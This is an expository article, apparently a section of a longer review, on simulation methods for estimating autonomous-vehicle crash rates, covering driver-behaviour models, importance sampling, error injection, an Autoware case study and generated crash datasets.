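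The shape of the model's distribution matters too. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, trained a network to predict the mean and standard deviation of a vehicle's next acceleration, and divided each prediction error by the predicted standard deviation. A Gaussian puts about one error in 1.7 million beyond five standard deviations. In their recordings from the United States, Europe and China, such errors were on average about 71,000 times as common. They propose a distribution with a heavier tail, in which the probability of an error larger than σ is

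δ(σ) = (1 + |σ|/a)^(1/k)

Here a is a positive scale, and k is a negative number that controls how slowly the tail falls. With values fitted to recordings of Waymo's cars, 3% of errors fall beyond five standard deviations and 0.5% beyond ten, where the Gaussian probability is about 10⁻²³. Chen and colleagues report that traffic simulated with this law has a realistic crash rate without later correction.

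The factor of 71,000 probably overstates how poorly the Gaussian shape fits. It implies that about 4% of errors exceed five standard deviations, which is the most that any distribution allows, so the network's predicted standard deviations were probably often too small. Like the Gaussian, the new distribution has a single peak, so it cannot represent separate modes. The network can widen the distribution in dense traffic by predicting a larger standard deviation, but the shape stays the same, so the model cannot make extreme errors more common there without also making moderate ones larger.

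### Filtering the crashes of a learned model

Learned traffic often has the opposite fault of crashing too much, because small errors accumulate in closed loop. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, built a simulator, NeuralNDE, that prevents most of these crashes just before they happen. They trained it on traffic at a busy two-lane Ann Arbor roundabout with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. The simulator repeats three steps every 0.4 seconds.

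1. The behaviour model, a transformer, receives the last two seconds of every vehicle's motion and predicts a Gaussian distribution for each vehicle's next positions. The simulator draws from these distributions.
2. The conflict critic checks whether any vehicles would overlap at the next step. If they would, it identifies the type of crash, such as a rear-end collision or a sideswipe, and accepts the crash with a probability specific to that type.
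3. If the critic rejects the crash, the safety mapping network changes the vehicles' movements to avoid it. This network learned from a physical rule in which two vehicles about to collide repel each other along their directions of travel.

Yan and colleagues set the acceptance probabilities in two stages. They begin with one probability for all crashes, run the simulator, and multiply the probability by the real crash rate divided by the simulated one. They repeat this until the rates agree. Then they adjust the probability for each crash type j:

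pₐ(j) = pᵤ · c(j) / s(j)

Here pᵤ is the common probability from the first stage, c(j) is type j's share of real crashes, and s(j) is its share of simulated crashes. Suppose pᵤ is 0.2%, and rear-end collisions make up a quarter of real crashes but half of simulated ones. The simulator then accepts a rear-end collision with a probability of 0.1%.

Over about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. The mix of crash types also matched police reports from 2016 to 2020. Both results are weak evidence that the behaviour model is accurate, because Yan and colleagues chose the acceptance probabilities to produce them. Crash severity and near misses are better evidence, since the calibration did not use them. Crash severity closely matched the police reports, and two measures of near misses closely matched the recordings: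 the distances between vehicles less than 10 metres apart, and the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it.

NeuralNDE's correction is an acceptance probability, which can only remove crashes, and Yan and colleagues introduced it because the uncorrected crash rate was too high. Chen and colleagues suggest a different reason for the correction, that models of this kind make dangerous deviations too rare. Both faults may be present, because sampling from a Gaussian can make two cars collide by chance and still rarely produce the late braking that causes real collisions.

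The critic looks only one step ahead, so it allows or prevents a crash 0.4 seconds before impact. The behaviour model determines how the danger develops before then, which is what a vehicle under test has to recognise. The acceptance probabilities are also fitted to encounters between human drivers, so if an autonomous vehicle pulled out too late, the safety mapping might save it with a manoeuvre no human driver would have managed in time.

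### Giving simulated drivers human errors

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues from the University of Michigan and its partners published a behavioural safety framework that starts instead from the causes of crashes. It uses a US survey of crash causes in which 41% of driver errors were classed as recognition errors (such as failing to notice another car), 33% as decision errors (such as misjudging a gap), 11% as performance errors (such as poor steering control) and 7% as sleep-related.

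At each step, every driver in the simulator has a small probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for some time. A driver who ignores the car alongside may cut in on it, and one who ignores an oncoming car may turn across its path. The mistake begins some time before any impact, so the vehicle under test has a chance to notice and react.

Liu and colleagues then calibrate the errors to real crash statistics. They predict the rate of crash type k as

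R̂ₖ = Σᵢ Aₖᵢ Iᵢ

where Aₖᵢ is the rate at which error i currently causes crashes of type k, and Iᵢ is a factor that scales the probability of that error. The optimisation chooses the factors that minimise the total absolute difference between predicted and real rates, keeping each factor between 0.5 and 2. For example, if ignoring the car ahead causes two rear-end collisions per million miles and the real figure is 1.5, its factor is 0.75. Crashes do not rise exactly in proportion to errors, so they run the simulation again after each adjustment and recalibrate.

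The calibrated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 on Michigan's roads, and its mix of crash types was similar to Ann Arbor's. As with NeuralNDE, this agreement mainly shows that the calibration worked. The simulation covers Mcity, the university's closed test track, which has no ordinary traffic. *Part II* therefore has no real measurements to compare with the simulated speeds, traffic density and waiting times at lights.

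Making a simulated driver ignore a neighbour is a natural way to model a recognition error, but a poor way to model a decision error. A driver who saw the oncoming car but misjudged its speed may still brake once the mistake becomes obvious, whereas one who has not seen it will not. The crash statistics are also incomplete. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simulating the Unseen* that police reports miss 30–40% of minor crashes, so a simulator calibrated to those reports would produce too few of them.

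### The same crash rate from different dangers

A simulator can match the human crash rate and still produce dangerous behaviour too often or too rarely. The crash rate depends on how often danger arises and how often people fail to escape it, and errors in the two can cancel out. In the merge example from the previous section, 2% of drivers left a gap of 8 metres, which was too small for the vehicle under test. The table compares two simulators of that merge, using invented crash figures.

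| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who leave an 8-metre gap | 2% | 0.2% |
| Human crashes per 8-metre gap | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Human crashes in 100,000 merges | 2 | 2 |
| Conflicts for the vehicle under test in 100,000 merges | 2,000 | 200 |

Calibration to human crashes cannot distinguish these simulators, although one produces ten times as many conflicts for the vehicle under test. Near misses reveal the difference, because human drivers in simulator A encounter ten times as many small gaps. Near misses are also common enough to count in recordings, so the near-miss comparison by Yan and colleagues is more useful than the match they report in crash rates.

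### Making danger frequent, then weighting it

Even with the right behaviour, a simulator that produces three crashes per million miles needs a great many miles to measure a crash rate. Importance sampling shortens the test by making dangerous behaviour common and then correcting for the change. Multiplying and dividing by another distribution, q(x), does not change the crash rate R, which averages over every way x that traffic could unfold, weighted by its natural probability p(x):

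R = Σₓ p(x) P(crash | x) = Σₓ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · P(crash | x)

The developer can therefore draw n runs from q instead of p and estimate the rate as

R ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The same formula works for conflicts. If the simulator produces 8-metre gaps in half of all merges instead of 2%, each such merge has a weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04. In 10,000 merges, about 5,000 are conflicts, and their weights add up to about 200, which gives the correct rate of 2%. Simulating these gaps at their natural rate would take 49 times as many merges for the same precision.

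The estimate is right on average as long as q gives some probability to every sequence of events that can lead to a crash in natural traffic. But in a long run with many vehicles, the weight is the product of one ratio for every altered decision, and it varies enormously between runs. If each altered decision multiplies the average squared weight by 1.25, ten of them multiply it by about 9 and a hundred by about five billion. A few runs with huge weights would then dominate the estimate.

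Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoid this by altering at most one vehicle at a time, and only at dangerous moments. At each step, they calculate a criticality for every manoeuvre u that a nearby vehicle could make in the current state s:

V(u) = p(u | s) · P(crash | s, u)

A manoeuvre scores highly if drivers are likely to make it and it is likely to cause a crash. The simulator picks the vehicle whose manoeuvres have the highest total criticality, C, and draws its next manoeuvre from

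q(u | s) = ε p(u | s) + (1 − ε) V(u)/C

where ε, between 0 and 1, is the share of natural behaviour in the mixture. All other vehicles keep to their natural probabilities. Feng and colleagues call the result a naturalistic and adversarial driving environment.

They tested two simulated autonomous vehicles on 400-metre stretches of motorway, and altered only 1.5–1.7% of the manoeuvres of nearby vehicles. For the safer vehicle, about 23,000 runs gave the same precision as 141 million runs in natural traffic, or about 6,000 times fewer. The other vehicle needed about 500 times fewer runs. Of the safer vehicle's runs, 4.6% ended in a crash, but after weighting, its estimated rate was one crash per 1.5 million miles, which agreed with the result in natural traffic.

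### What the weights cannot correct

The natural probability p in the weight comes from the behaviour model, so errors in that model carry over into the importance-sampling estimate. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in 2% of encounters on the road, but the model gives it a probability of 0.2%. If the test produces cut-ins in half of its runs, each resulting crash should have a weight of 0.04 but gets 0.004. The estimated crash rate from cut-ins is then ten times too low, however many runs the developer makes. If cut-ins cause half of the vehicle's crashes, the estimated total is about 55% of the true rate.

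Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that it agrees with their own model of natural traffic. They built this model by counting how often drivers made each manoeuvre in 186 million data points from motorway driving. It allows a lane change to either side and 31 levels of acceleration, with braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. An emergency stop on a dry road can be about twice as hard. The model gives such a stop zero probability, and weighting the simulation results cannot correct for that.

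A simulator can also produce dangerous combinations too rarely, even if it reproduces each condition at the right rate. Li and colleagues criticise simulators for varying conditions such as slippery roads and delayed braking independently. If each occurs in 1% of cases, such a simulator combines them in one case in 10,000. But if a tenth of drivers brake late on slippery roads, the true rate is one in 1,000. Li and colleagues add that developers usually report total simulated distance, which does not show whether such combinations occurred.

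Another limit is that the simulator has to estimate the crash probability in the criticality formula before the test, using a stand-in for the vehicle under test. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, warn that the test may underestimate the real vehicle's crash rate if that vehicle has weaknesses the stand-in lacks.

An unbiased estimate is right on average, but it can still usually be too low. Suppose natural traffic exposes a weakness once in a million runs, through a manoeuvre that the stand-in handles safely. With ε at 0.5, the test produces that manoeuvre half as often as natural traffic does, so the weakness appears once in two million runs, with a weight of 2. A test of 100,000 runs has a 95% chance of missing it. Yang and colleagues therefore combine several stand-ins and adjust their shares as results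 from the real vehicle come in.

### A crash rate for Autoware

*Part II* applies error injection and importance sampling to the open-source driving system Autoware. In about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware passed only six of the 14 scenario tests. The simulator gave it the exact positions of all other road users, so these crashes reflect its decisions and not the quality of its sensors.

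The simulator does not need to be finely calibrated to show a gap this large. If the simulated drivers made dangerous mistakes ten times too often, and Autoware's crashes rose in proportion, its true crash rate would still be about 100 times the human rate. But the same error could make a safe vehicle look unsafe if its true crash rate were close to the human one.

The laps also revealed specific faults. When another car edged into a small roundabout and the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed the problem after the testers reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of a junction for a car that was approaching a red light, because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights. When it had priority, it slowed for aggressive drivers only after they had entered its path, which led to several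 crashes.

### Realistic crashes without a rate

Other methods try to generate crashes directly. Many search for movements that make another vehicle hit the vehicle under test, and the results often look like deliberate attacks. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that in two earlier methods, Strive and LD-scene, the other vehicle usually kept accelerating until impact. In real crashes, drivers increasingly brake as the collision approaches.

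The CrashSim system starts from a recorded scene of ordinary driving. A model that takes both images and text picks a vehicle that could plausibly cause a crash, using US statistics on how common each type of crash is. CrashSim then finds a similar real crash in a small library and uses its timing and relative motion to steer a diffusion model trained on ordinary traffic.

Drivers in the real crashes spent 32% of the sequence in an emergency response such as hard braking, compared with 22% in CrashSim and 12% when Peng and colleagues removed the library. The mix of crash types was also close to the real one. About 9% of the generated scenarios would have to change category to match it exactly, compared with 28% without the model that interprets the scene. Lane-change crashes were still too common because the original recordings contained many cars in adjacent lanes.

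Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes. They tested five planners that had performed almost equally well in ordinary scenes, where the gap between the best and worst was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On nuCrash, the gap was 0.58. nuCrash is therefore good for finding weaknesses, and its drivers' reactions make those weaknesses more believable than ones exposed by a car that accelerates into the crash.

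But the mix of crash types gives only each type's share of crashes, not the number of crashes per mile. A planner that fails in 30% of nuCrash scenarios might crash once in a thousand miles or once in a million, depending on how often such situations arise on the road. Adversarial searches have the same limitation unless each scenario comes with its probability of occurring in natural driving, as in the method of Feng and colleagues.

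The mix of crashes that human drivers have may not be the right target for an autonomous vehicle. Rear-end collisions are common partly because people follow too closely or look away. A vehicle that does neither might have few of them, but often fail in a situation that human drivers handle easily and that therefore seldom appears in crash records. To estimate that risk, a developer would have to count how often the situation arises in ordinary traffic, including when nobody crashes.
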